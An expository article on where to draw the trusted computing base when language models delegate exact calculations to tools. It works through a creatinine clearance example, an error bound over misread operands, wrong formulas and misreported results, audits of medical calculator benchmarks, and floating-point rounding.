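# Trusted computing base design for language model systems that delegate exact computation

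## Language models, exact calculation and the trusted computing base

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, one short piece at a time. When a question needs a calculation, the model can write out an answer directly or pass the calculation to a separate program that computes it exactly. Using the separate program removes most of the doubt about the arithmetic, but the answer still depends on finding the right numbers, picking the right formula, sending the right request and writing down the result correctly.

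In computer security, a system's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure can break a stated guarantee. If a component outside the base misbehaves, the guarantee still holds. The trusted boundary separates the components inside the base from those outside it. Designers of a system in which a language model delegates its calculations must decide where to draw this boundary, and in particular whether the model itself can stay outside it.

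### A creatinine clearance from a patient note

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, describe a case small enough to follow in full. The note concerns a man of 87, who is 163 cm tall, weighs 48 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and the rate at which they clear it indicates how well they work. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates that rate, in millilitres per minute, from age in years, weight in kilograms and the creatinine level:

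creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × serum creatinine)

For this patient it gives (140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 25.24 mL/min.

Height and sex do not appear in that line, but they help determine which weight to use. The question attached to the note requires an adjusted body weight if the patient weighs more than his ideal weight, which depends on height and sex. This man weighs less than his ideal weight of 59.6 kg, so his actual weight goes into the formula.

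### From probabilities to a tool call

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score z_i for every token i in its vocabulary, and the software around it turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If the model writes "25.24" without help, it produces the number through several such draws in a row. jmason.ie's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab as saying that asking ChatGPT the same question several times gives different results.

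Output often still varies when the temperature is set to zero, even though the software then takes the most probable token every time. According to the same article, quoted in Willison (2025), the main reason is that the load on a server varies, and with it the number of requests the server processes together. That number affects how the hardware rounds intermediate results, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

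A tool call is model output in a fixed format that other software treats as a request to run a program. The developer first supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies the inputs it accepts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the next steps in its documentation. Generation stops when the model produces a call. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the message carries the tool's name, an identifier and the input. For the patient above, the input would hold the sex, age, weight, height and creatinine level. The developer's code extracts these fields, runs the matching program and sends back the result in a new message, which the model uses to write its reply.

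So control leaves the model at one definite point and returns at another. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that "the model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software passes arguments to tools and returns the results. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a paper on securing such systems, calls this software scaffolding. But the model still generates the text before and after the calculation by random sampling, including the "48" in the weight field and the sentence that tells a doctor the result. Designers can avoid sampling the final text, as in the system of Zhong and colleagues, which returns the program's output directly as the answer.

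Early methods for this kind of delegation appeared in 2022 and 2023. In 2022, Wenhu Chen and colleagues proposed Program of Thoughts, a prompting method in which the model writes its reasoning as a program and an interpreter does the computation. Program-aided language models (PAL), from Luyu Gao and colleagues, worked in much the same way. Toolformer, from Timo Schick and colleagues, trained a model to insert calls to a calculator and other tools into its own text. Zhong and colleagues have a large model write one program per medical formula in advance, test it on eight examples and keep it for later patients, whereas PAL and Program of Thoughts generate a new program for each question. A smaller model then only fills in the inputs to the stored program.

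Whatever the arrangement, the path from the patient's note to the number has five steps:

1. Read the operands. An operand is a value on which the calculation operates, with its unit and the parameter it fills. Here 87 has to go in as the age and 48 as the weight in kilograms.
2. Choose the formula, which includes the rule about actual and adjusted weight.
3. Make the call, with the right tool and complete inputs.
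4. Compute.
5. Report the result, 25.24 mL/min, to the person who needs it.

An exact program takes care of the computing. Some simple arithmetic gives a feeling for what remains. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, a *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026)

 paper on agent security, works out what happens when language model agents act in a chain: if each is right 94.3% of the time, n of them in a row are right 0.943^n of the time. Put the same figure, purely as an illustration, on the four steps other than computing, and let the computing never fail. If errors are independent and never cancel, about 79% of the answers come out right.

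### Deterministic, exact, correct

Determinism, exactness and correctness are different properties of a program, though people often confuse them. A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is exact if it makes no approximations, or rounds only by a stated rule. It is correct if it computes the function the user intended. A program can be deterministic but not exact, or deterministic and exact but not correct.

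Language models can be deterministic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes changes to SGLang, a program for running language models, that make its output independent of how many requests the server handles at once. A user can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random draws, to get the same sampled text every time, even at a temperature above zero. The changes slow inference by about 34% on average. They don't make the answers more accurate, so a model that misplaces a digit will repeat the error whenever it runs with the same prompt and seed.

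Even in the small medical case, an exact program that prints decimals needs a written rule for rounding. The patient's clearance is 530/21, whose decimal expansion, 25.238095…, never ends, so any program that prints it as a decimal has to round it.

Zhong and colleagues give an example of a deterministic program that makes no arithmetic errors but returns the wrong answer. The program was meant to convert an oral dose of 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone into the equivalent dose of another steroid, dexamethasone. It searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Because "hydrocortisone" contains "cortisone", the program treated the drug as cortisone, computed 162.935 × 0.75 / 25 = 4.88805 and returned 4.89 mg. The reference answer is 6.029 mg. The model had read every operand correctly, and a second run would have returned 4.89 mg again.

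Conversely, a model without a calculator can be nearly always correct and still offer no guarantee. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 long additions and multiplications. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 217. Its three wrong answers were complete numbers in the same form as the right ones, so a reader could not tell from their form which to doubt.

### The trusted computing base

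The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), which security engineers call the Orange Book, gives the classic definition of a trusted computing base. The Department wrote it mainly to rate commercial computers that would hold classified information. Its glossary defines the base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. The protection does not depend on trusting elements outside the base.

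According to the same glossary entry, correct enforcement depends both on the mechanisms inside the base and on "the correct input by system administrative personnel of parameters", such as a user's security clearance. If an administrator enters the wrong clearance, the wrong person can read a file even though every mechanism works perfectly. Similarly, if a language model gives a calculator the wrong weight, the result can be wrong even though the calculator works perfectly.

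Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, define the base by dependence. It is the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from "a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security". Their example is a decision about whether to grant someone access to a file. Gathering the evidence may take searches through databases and messages to distant servers, but once the evidence is there, a very simple algorithm can check that it justifies the decision. With the right organisation, only that algorithm and the encryption it relies on, including the keys, belong to the base. (Small proof checkers apply the same idea to mathematics.)

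They then correct their definition slightly. A failure outside the base can make the system refuse access that it should have granted, but cannot make it grant access that it should have refused. They call such a system "fail-secure". In an equivalent system for calculation, a fault outside the base could prevent the user from getting an answer but could not produce a wrong one.

Both definitions concern security policies, but they need little change to cover a medical formula. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already extends the reference monitor, one of the Orange Book's central ideas, to any mechanism that enforces a constraint. The guarantee must be definite, because it determines what the base includes. If the guarantee is that the returned number equals the Cockcroft-Gault formula applied to the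 inputs received, the base includes the calculator and whatever runs it. If the guarantee is that the number on the doctor's screen is this patient's estimated clearance, the base also includes whatever read the note, chose the formula, carried the messages and wrote the reply.

### Trusted and trustworthy

In security terminology, a component is trusted as soon as a guarantee relies on it, whether or not anyone has good grounds for relying on it. A hospital that feeds patient weights extracted by a model straight into a dosing formula has trusted the model, even if nobody there decided to. NIST defines trust as a belief that an entity meets certain expectations and can therefore "be relied upon", and trustworthiness as being worthy of that trust. The good grounds are called assurance, which NIST defines as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds.

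Designers want the base small because assurance takes a lot of work. This reasoning comes from a 1972 study by James P. Anderson & Co. for the US Air Force, which the Department of Defense used as the foundation of its criteria. The study described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data against a list of what that program may do. It required the mechanism to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. The Orange Book adds that confidence in the base becomes harder to establish as the amount of code in it grows. When the base includes most of the system, evaluators must rely mostly on tests, which can't be exhaustive for something so complex.

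A Cockcroft-Gault function is only a few lines long, so a pharmacist and a programmer could read it together in a few minutes. Zhong and colleagues extract the inputs with Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion numerical weights, which nobody can check by reading them.

The requirement that the system always invoke the mechanism is easier to overlook. In the ordinary tool loop, as Anthropic describes it, the model determines when and how to call a tool. If it writes "about 25 mL/min" without a call, the exact program has not run, and no guarantee about that program covers the reply. A designer who wants the guarantee to cover every answer has to enforce the call in ordinary code.

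Inspection depends partly on documentation. The Department of Defense required the basis for trusting a mechanism to be documented clearly enough for outsiders to examine the evidence independently. For a calculator, this would mean documenting at least the source of the formula, the code, the rounding rule and the tests.

### Where current designs put the model

Recent work on agents, meaning language models that act through tools, has adopted the term "trusted computing base", but the lists of trusted components differ. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* proposes Trinity, a design that moves trust out of the model and into five conventional parts, including a parser, a policy engine and an audit log. None of the five may depend on a language model. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, also gives model output no role in enforcing policy. Its list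 is longer and includes underlying dependencies: the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator who approves an action. *AGATE* (2026), a defence against attacks on agents, points out that a system still depends on its surrounding software even when the declared base leaves that software out.

Unlike the other designs, the survey *SoK* (2026) counts the model's weights and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) as part of the trusted computing base. It also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs. The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because *SoK* includes anything whose compromise would undermine security, which altered weights could clearly do, while the other designs list the parts that enforce a policy.

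All of these lists support guarantees about actions, such as which files an agent may change or where it may send data. A model that calls a permitted calculator with a weight of 84 kg instead of 48 violates none of these guarantees. Every component of Trinity could therefore work as designed while the doctor receives a wrong clearance. If the guarantee is to cover the answer, the trusted computing base must include the model that copies the weight, unless something else checks the copy.

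## What an exact calculation does and does not establish

A common argument for giving a language model a calculator is that the program is exact, so the answer is right if the model called it. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) give a version of this argument in passing in *Close enough?*, a study of how small models multiply. They write that models in commercial use often turn to tools for larger calculations "to guarantee a correct answer", but immediately add that these models are still fallible.

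The answer can be wrong even when both premises hold. If a model reads the patient's creatinine as 1.1 mg/dL instead of 1.4, an exact Cockcroft-Gault function returns 32.12 mL/min instead of 25.24.

### The missing premises

The argument needs a premise for each of the five steps, from reading the note to reporting the result. The common version includes only the premises that the program computes exactly and that the model called it. It omits the premises that the operands are right, that the formula is the right one for the question, and that the reply gives the program's result unchanged.

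Some early advocates of delegation were more careful. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, wrote that an interpreter can perform any complex computation accurately "given the correctly generated program". Their own results show how much that condition matters. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, their method solved 72.0%, although an interpreter did all the computing. They then made a harder version by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, and the score fell to 61.2%. An interpreter handles seven-digit numbers as reliably as small ones, so the drop must come from the programs the model wrote or from oddities in the altered questions. (The same model without an interpreter fell much further, from 65.6% to 23.1%.)

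The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes, in general terms, that an interpreter will run a program whether or not it is correct, and does not check for mistakes in translating the problem into code.

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad is a small model trained to do exact arithmetic on a worksheet. Mohsenvand trained a version of it to call the sheet during a conversation and gave it 1,069 GSM8K problems. It called the sheet on 619 of them and solved 327 of those. Conventional integer arithmetic executed every call, so none of the 292 wrong answers came from an error in the sheet's arithmetic. The original model, without the sheet, had solved 368 of the same 619. The new version also did worse on the problems it answered without the sheet, so Mohsenvand attributed the decline to a loss of multi-step reasoning skill during training.

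Choosing the formula is a large part of the difficulty in technical work. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) tested models on textbook calculations about the airflow and heating of hypersonic vehicles. A calculator raised the share of exact answers from 52.4% to 57.1% for GPT-5.2 and from 33.3% to 38.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those percentages would fit a set of 42 problems, in which case each model gained two exact answers, too few to give a good estimate of the benefit. Even with the calculator, over 40% of GPT-5.2's answers were not exact. Across the 13 models in the main study, choosing the wrong formula was the most common error, at about 18% of all classified errors.

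A model can also fail to call a tool or misreport its result. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro add long numbers with access to Python. It usually wrote a short script and got the sum right. The remaining errors occurred when it skipped the tool or miscopied the tool's answer. In *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the calculator's output with the correct final answer. Three models still got between 6.6% and 17.8% of their word problems wrong. The set-up may have caused some of these errors, since a model that asks for an intermediate result and receives the final answer may well go on calculating with it.

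### A bound on wrong answers

Mohsenvand proves a theorem that connects these faults to the probability of a wrong answer. It covers a computation with any number of calls, K, in which later calls may use earlier results. Each call i has an input, a function T_i that the program computes (the "table", because Sketchpad's procedures follow lookup tables) and a result r_i. A combining program g turns the results into the final answer. The inputs, functions and combining program each have an intended version, which is the one that would have been right for the question.

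If every call returns exactly what its table prescribes for the input it received, a wrong final answer requires at least one of three faults:

- a wrong table: for some call, the function differs from the intended one on the intended input;
- a wrong transcription: for some call, the system passes on a different input from the intended one, even when all earlier results are right;
- a wrong combining program: the system gets a different answer from the intended one, even when all the results are right.

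The proof follows the calls in order. Suppose none of these faults occurs. No results precede the first call, so its input is right, its function is right and therefore its result is right. The second call then works from a correct result and is right for the same reasons, and so on to the last. The combining program receives correct results and produces the correct answer. A wrong answer is therefore impossible without a fault, and it follows that

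P(wrong answer) ≤ P(some table wrong) + P(some transcription wrong) + P(combining program wrong).

Mohsenvand checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. A fuller version in the appendix drops the assumption that the calls execute exactly and adds a fourth possible fault, execution error, whose probability becomes a fourth term in the sum. That version suits a model that does its own arithmetic.

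The creatinine clearance illustrates the definitions. With elementary operations it takes four calls: 140 − 87 = 53, then 53 × 48 = 2,544, then 72 × 1.4 = 100.8, and finally 2,544 / 100.8 = 25.238…. If the model passes 1.1 instead of 1.4 to the second multiplication, the division also receives a wrong number. Only the multiplication has a wrong transcription, though, because each call is tested on the assumption that the earlier results were right, so an error counts once however many later results it affects.

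How a mistake is classified depends on how much each call computes. A model that starts from 150 instead of 140 has used the wrong formula, but if the system makes four elementary calls, this is a wrong transcription under the theorem. If the system makes a single call to a stored function, choosing the wrong function gives a wrong table. Each type of fault then corresponds to a step between the patient's note and the answer: misread operands are wrong transcriptions, a wrong formula is a wrong table, and a misreported result is a fault in the combining program.

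### Why the sum is only a ceiling

The bound holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The actual rate of wrong answers can be lower than the bound.

Faults can overlap. If the model misreads a patient's weight and also picks the wrong formula, the sum counts two faults even though the doctor receives only one wrong answer.

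Faults can also leave the answer unchanged. If the model reads the man's height as 165 cm instead of 163, he still weighs less than his ideal weight, so the formula still uses his actual weight and the clearance stays the same. Two errors can cancel. A weight of 24 kg with a creatinine of 0.7 mg/dL gives the same 25.24 mL/min as 48 kg with 1.4 mg/dL. In one of Mohsenvand's tests on algebra problems, one arithmetic result was deliberately corrupted in each of 200 runs, and the final answer did not change in 15 of them.

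Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.2 had to prove that certain aerodynamic coefficients stop depending on speed at very high speeds. The model used a theory that holds only at moderate supersonic speeds, yet it reached the expected conclusion. A test that checked only the conclusion would have marked the proof correct. Evaluators therefore need to measure the error rate of a step separately from the rate of wrong answers.

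None of this requires the faults to be independent, meaning that one fault makes another neither more nor less likely. Independence is hard to defend here, because a badly written note can easily cause both a misread value and a wrong choice of formula. Within arithmetic itself, independence is sometimes a reasonable approximation. Bie and colleagues looked at additions with 15 places where a carry was a close call, and found that several models erred at these places roughly independently and at a constant rate. The fit was not perfect, and some models did better than predicted at the last such carry. A model that erred independently at a rate of 1% per place would get 14.0% of these sums wrong. Adding the rates gives a ceiling of 15%, which holds whether or not the errors are independent.

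A bound this general can be useless. If a calculation has 60 operands and each is misread 2% of the time, the bound on the probability of at least one misreading is 120%, and no probability can exceed 100% anyway.

### An invented example

Take a system in which the model misreads an operand in 2% of questions, picks the wrong formula in 1%, misreports the result in 0.1% and makes an arithmetic error in 1%. These rates are invented. The bound is

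2% + 1% + 0.1% + 1% = 4.1%.

An exact program removes the last term and lowers the bound to 3.1%. In 10,000 questions, that means at most 310 wrong answers instead of 410. Halving the misreadings without an exact program would lower the bound by the same amount.

The improvement may be smaller than the bound. If the faults are independent and every fault makes the answer wrong, the rate of wrong answers falls from 4.05% to 3.08%. If all the arithmetic errors occur in questions where the model has also misread an operand, perfect arithmetic does not lower the rate, because those answers would still be wrong.

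The example also assumes that adding a tool leaves the other rates unchanged, but there is some evidence against this. According to *From Proof to Program* (2025), models with a code interpreter made fewer algebraic and arithmetic errors but in nearly all cases more errors of logic and unjustified assumption, and fewer of their solutions were free of error. GPT-5 graded the solutions and was also one of the models tested, so the exact rates deserve some caution. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), models predicted the output of program code. A tool cut Gemini 2.5's computation errors from 82 to 36, but the model made some new errors even though it had received the correct calculation.

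Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect. They added distracting but irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems and compared models with a calculator against the same models writing out their reasoning unaided, a method known as chain of thought. The calculator made all of them worse:

| Model | Chain of thought | With calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | 75.8% |
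| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the process of calling tools. To isolate that effect, they gave the models a dummy tool that returned nothing useful, and Qwen3-4B's score dropped to 30.6%. Real calculator results then restored 21.4 points. The dummy tool probably exaggerates the loss, since a calculator that returns nothing useful is worse than no calculator, but the comparison in the table doesn't depend on it. The models tested are small or older, and grade-school problems leave a calculator little to improve. A current model that handles tool calls well may lose nothing. Still, a designer who adds a calculator should measure end-to-end accuracy again instead of subtracting the old arithmetic errors from the old error total.

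### Do the best models still need a calculator?

In the invented example, arithmetic goes wrong 1% of the time. If the best models now err much less often, delegation removes a very small source of error. Mohsenvand compared Sketchpad with ten language models on 220 problems, having registered the problems and the scoring rule in advance. The problems covered five lengths of sum, from 10 to 1,000 digits per number, and six lengths of product, from 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems for each length. The prompt asked for the exact integer in a box, and only an exact match counted as correct. The strongest models ran at a high reasoning setting with a limit of 32,768 tokens for reasoning and answer together, and a reply that reached the limit without an answer counted as wrong.

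| System | Sums, 10 to 100 digits (60) | Sums, 300 digits (20) | Sums, 1,000 digits (20) | All products (120) | Total (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketchpad | 60 | 20 | 20 | 120 | 220 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 18 | 19 | 120 | 217 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 19 | 17 | 120 | 216 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 | 18 | 9 | 120 | 207 |

Each model attempted each problem once, so the one-problem gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't show which is more accurate. These three models made no mistakes on products or on sums of up to 100 digits, and few people outside mathematics and cryptography add numbers longer than that.

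The models also failed in different ways. Nine of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors were replies that ran out of tokens, which ordinary software can detect. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's errors were finished answers, well within the token budget, that differed from the correct sum in 1 to 637 digits.

Progress within a year looks considerable. When Bie and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others on sums of 1 to 100 digits, most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since Bie and colleagues told the models to write only the answer, while Mohsenvand let models reason at length first.

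Weaker models still need help with arithmetic. The five other large models in Mohsenvand's comparison, all open-weight, solved between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems. Qwen3.5-0.8B, from which Mohsenvand built Sketchpad, solved at most 23. Bolton and colleagues tested five models of similar size on 16,991 much easier products, none harder than three digits by four, and the best model got 60.8% right. Developers often choose small models because they are cheap to run, and for a system built on one, the arithmetic term may be the largest.

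### Measured accuracy and guarantees

A score of 217 out of 220 describes one model on one set of problems. It can be used to estimate how the model would do on similar problems, but the estimate depends heavily on the mix. Without the 1,000-digit sums, Gemini 4 Argon's score would rise from 94% to 99%. A guarantee, by contrast, covers every input that meets its stated conditions, including inputs nobody has tried. Sketchpad's perfect score is also only a measurement. Sketchpad's guarantee comes from checking every elementary step the model can encounter and proving that correct steps produce correct results.

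Tests can miss rare errors. GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes on the 180 problems outside the two longest groups of sums. A model that failed once in every 1,000 such problems would also get all 180 right about five times in six, yet it would give about 1,000 wrong answers over a million calculations. Testing more problems lowers the error rate that could go unnoticed, but never to zero, and the results are weak evidence about inputs unlike those in the test.

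Small error rates also add up within a single task. If a model performs 1,000 arithmetic operations to prepare one report and gets each wrong one time in 10,000, the probability of an error in the report could be as high as 10%.

For many uses, though, high accuracy is enough. Someone who asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill doesn't need a proof that the answer is right, and the best models rarely make mistakes with numbers of that size. Some uses also tolerate small errors. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got a product wrong, it was off by 1.1% on average. An error of that size is harmless in a rough estimate of how much paint to buy, but not in an invoice that has to match a payment to the cent. The average also doesn't show how large the worst errors were.

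A more serious argument for settling for accuracy is that guaranteeing the arithmetic may barely reduce errors. Suppose the model gets the arithmetic wrong once in 10,000 questions and misreads an operand in 2% of them. A guarantee for the arithmetic then lowers the bound on those two faults from 2.01% to 2%. Nobody would notice the difference in the answers, and the same effort spent on reading could achieve far more. On this view, guaranteeing the arithmetic is worth the effort only when the other terms in the bound are already small.

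The weak point of the argument is the word "paying". Sketchpad takes a median of 7 seconds to do a division on a laptop, but an ordinary calculator function is easy to write and returns its result almost at once. Knowing that the function is exact also helps an engineer investigate a wrong clearance, because they can go straight to the inputs, the formula and the reply. The tests by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the drawbacks of ordinary delegation come from the tool call, and these drawbacks vary from model to model.

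Exact execution sets the arithmetic term of the error bound to zero for every input. The other terms are the rates of misreading, wrong formulas and misreporting. If these rates come from tests, their sum is an estimate, valid only for questions like those in the tests, so the bound as a whole is not guaranteed.

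## What has to be trusted in the program that calculates

The arithmetic term of the error bound is zero only if the exact program has no faults. A mistake in writing the program, choosing how it stores numbers or running it on a computer produces a wrong number that looks as good as a right one. How much a designer has to trust depends mainly on how much of the calculation the program takes over from the model.

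### Calculators, libraries and interpreters

Developers mostly use one of three kinds of program:

| Exact program | What it adds to the trusted computing base | What the model still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator with a few operations | Number parser, arithmetic routines, rounding rule | Formula, order of steps, operands |
| Library of domain calculators | The same, plus every formula, constant, threshold and unit conversion | Choice of calculator, operands |
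| General interpreter | The language implementation, its libraries and usually a sandbox | The whole program, operands |

A plain calculator is the easiest to check, because a reviewer can read all of its code. But it guarantees only that each operation is right. For the 87-year-old patient, the model would still have to reproduce the Cockcroft-Gault formula and break it into four calls in the right order.

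A library function supports a stronger guarantee, that the returned number is the Cockcroft-Gault clearance for the inputs received, but it adds the formula and its constants to the trusted computing base. Some patients need several calculators, with the result of one going into the next, so whatever passes values between them must also be correct. According to *MedCalc-Pro* (2026), which proposes a system for such cases, earlier frameworks typically assume one calculator per patient.

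With an interpreter, the model writes the program itself. Suppose it writes this line for the same patient:

clearance = (140 - age) * weight / 72 * creatinine

Python evaluates multiplication and division from left to right, so it multiplies by the creatinine level at the end instead of dividing by it. The resulting clearance is 49.47 mL/min, almost twice the correct 25.24. The interpreter ran the line correctly, and a designer may have good reason to trust it, but the program is unverified model output, as open to doubt as anything else the model writes.

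Designers accept this because libraries are incomplete. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which the model receives the patient note, the formula and the variables and writes a program. The software that runs the program contains no medical formulas or constants. The system could attempt all 55 calculators in *MedCalc-Bench*, a widely used test of language models on medical calculations, while the library it was compared with implemented only 22. The model doesn't have to remember the formula, but it can still mistranslate it into code, as in the line above.

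### The trial by Goodell and colleagues

*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (Ahn, 2026) summarises a trial by Goodell and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) that compared domain calculators with a code interpreter. Domain calculators cut wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents built on Meta's LLaMA models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents built on OpenAI's GPT models. They also did better than a code interpreter alone and better than retrieval, which gives the model reference texts to consult.

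Ahn names only the model families, but the models can't be newer than 2025. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes without help. The starting error rates also depend on the tasks. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* cites a different result from the same trial, in which ChatGPT without tools got about a third of its attempts wrong across 48 calculation tasks.

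If both kinds of agent used the same calculators, the gap between 16% and 4.8% must come from the models, which still had to choose a calculator and fill in its inputs. For the same reason, 4.8% is not the error rate of the calculators.

Later work suggests that much of the benefit comes from the formula inside the calculator. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) tested GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model from Zhipu AI, on 1,100 questions. The model answered 51.9% correctly with the ordinary prompt and 81.5% when the prompt also contained the calculator's specification. It had access to Python in both conditions, although the prompt did not tell it to use Python, so access to an interpreter did not make up for the missing specification.

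Krohn-Grimberghe then gave a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still got wrong with the best prompt. With search and tools, it solved 140 of them. If it could also solve every question that GLM-4.6V got right, its overall score would be 94.7%. On these figures, a strong model with the formula in front of it may need a domain library much less than the models in Goodell's trial did. But the library's code stays the same from patient to patient, so people can review it before anyone relies on it, which is an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

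### Errors in the reference calculators

Even published calculators need that review. Krohn-Grimberghe compared all 55 reference calculators in MedCalc-Bench with their clinical sources, wrote tests for each, and used language models to help review the code. The audit found more than 20 errors. Of the 20 that were categorized, nine were errors in formulas or logic, five were implementation bugs, three were wrong thresholds, and three were problems of precision or rounding. These 20 errors were in 18 calculators, about a third of the collection, and one shared rounding function.

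Some of the mistakes were tiny in the code and large in their effect:

- The code for the Charlson comorbidity index, a score for a patient's other illnesses, looked for liver disease under the misspelt name "liver_diease". It never found any, so no patient with liver disease received the points for it.
- A calculator for opioid doses converted fentanyl patches into equivalent morphine with a factor of 0.13. The audit corrected the factor to 2.4, about 18 times as much.
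- The code for Child-Pugh, a liver score, contained the molecular weight of bilirubin as 548.66 instead of 584.66, with two digits swapped.
- In CURB-65, a pneumonia score, the limit for blood urea nitrogen was "above 19" instead of "above 20" mg/dL, so a patient with exactly 20 got a point too many.

As with the hydrocortisone converter, exact arithmetic would not have prevented any of these faults. The audit also replaced MELD-Na, another liver score, with the newer MELD 3.0, but this correction is more debatable because a calculator may compute the older score correctly. Its documentation has to name the version before anyone can decide whether the result is right.

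The benchmark's reference answers came from these calculators, so the faults also affected model scores. GPT-5.2-Thinking left 58 questions unsolved. Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of those to faulty reference answers or grading and 29 to the model, and could not confidently attribute the other 10 to either. Counting the 19 and the 10 as correct would raise the estimated score from 94.7% to 97.4%. The 19 may be an undercount because the specifications in the prompts came from the benchmark's own code, so a model that followed a faulty formula could match a reference answer with the same fault. A single researcher did the audit with substantial help from language models, and a second team should repeat it.

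*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, found a much larger effect on scores. It judged at least 27% of the test answers in the benchmark's first release to be probably wrong or impossible to compute from the note. Grading leading models against the original answers understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points. The 27% includes more than calculator faults, because GPT-4 had extracted the inputs from the notes and sometimes misread them. The replacement answers, on which at least four of five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to agree, are also imperfect. Physicians recomputed 50 of the most disputed cases and agreed with the new answer in 74% and with the original in 20%.

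Libraries written by models raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *AgentMD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 turned abstracts of medical papers into 2,164 calculators. Annotators examined 100 of them and rated the computing logic 87.6% correct on average. If that sample is representative, about 270 calculators in the library have faulty or incomplete logic, although the most common fault, a missing Python function, is easy to detect. Of 500 test calculations, 458 (91.6%) matched a manual calculation. The rate fell to 84% in 100 harder cases, many of them close to a decision threshold.

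Zhong and colleagues test each stored program on eight examples, which will catch a program that crashes or gets the formula badly wrong. But a program with a bug that affects one patient in ten will pass eight randomly chosen tests about 43% of the time (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43).

### How a correct formula gives an inexact result

A program with the right formula can still give an inexact result because of how it stores numbers. Most programming languages use binary floating point for numbers with a fractional part. In the common 64-bit format, a number is an integer of at most 53 binary digits multiplied by a power of two. One tenth can't be written that way, just as one third has no finite decimal expansion, so the computer stores the nearest number that can.

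The sum 0.1 + 0.2 shows the consequences. In units of 2^−55 (about 2.8 × 10^−17), the computer stores 0.1 as 3,602,879,701,896,397 and 0.2 as 7,205,759,403,792,794. Their exact sum is 10,808,639,105,689,191 units. But between 0.25 and 0.5 the format can represent only even numbers of units, so the computer has to round to a total ending in 190 or 192, which are equally close. The usual rule for ties picks the number whose last stored binary digit is zero, here the one ending in 192. The stored value nearest to 0.3 is the one ending in 190, so the sum prints as 0.30000000000000004 and a test of whether it equals 0.3 fails.

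An error in the seventeenth digit has no medical importance by itself, but it can matter when a program compares the result with a limit, as many clinical scores do. In this format, 0.1 + 0.2 exceeds a limit of 0.3, so a patient could get a point that exact arithmetic would not give.

Other formats avoid this error. Integers are exact as long as they fit, which is why accounting programs often count in cents. Decimal formats store 0.1 exactly and give 0.3 for the sum, but they round one third. Rational numbers, which the program stores as pairs of integers, represent 0.1, one third and the patient's clearance of 530/21 exactly.

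Rational arithmetic can be cumbersome. In a calculation Krohn-Grimberghe mentions, GLM-4.7 had to evaluate 0.9938^53 without tools and got 0.724583, while the correct value is about 0.7192. A rational type can hold the result exactly, but the full decimal has 212 places. Most square roots and logarithms can't be written as exact fractions, so the developer has to state a precision and a rounding rule.

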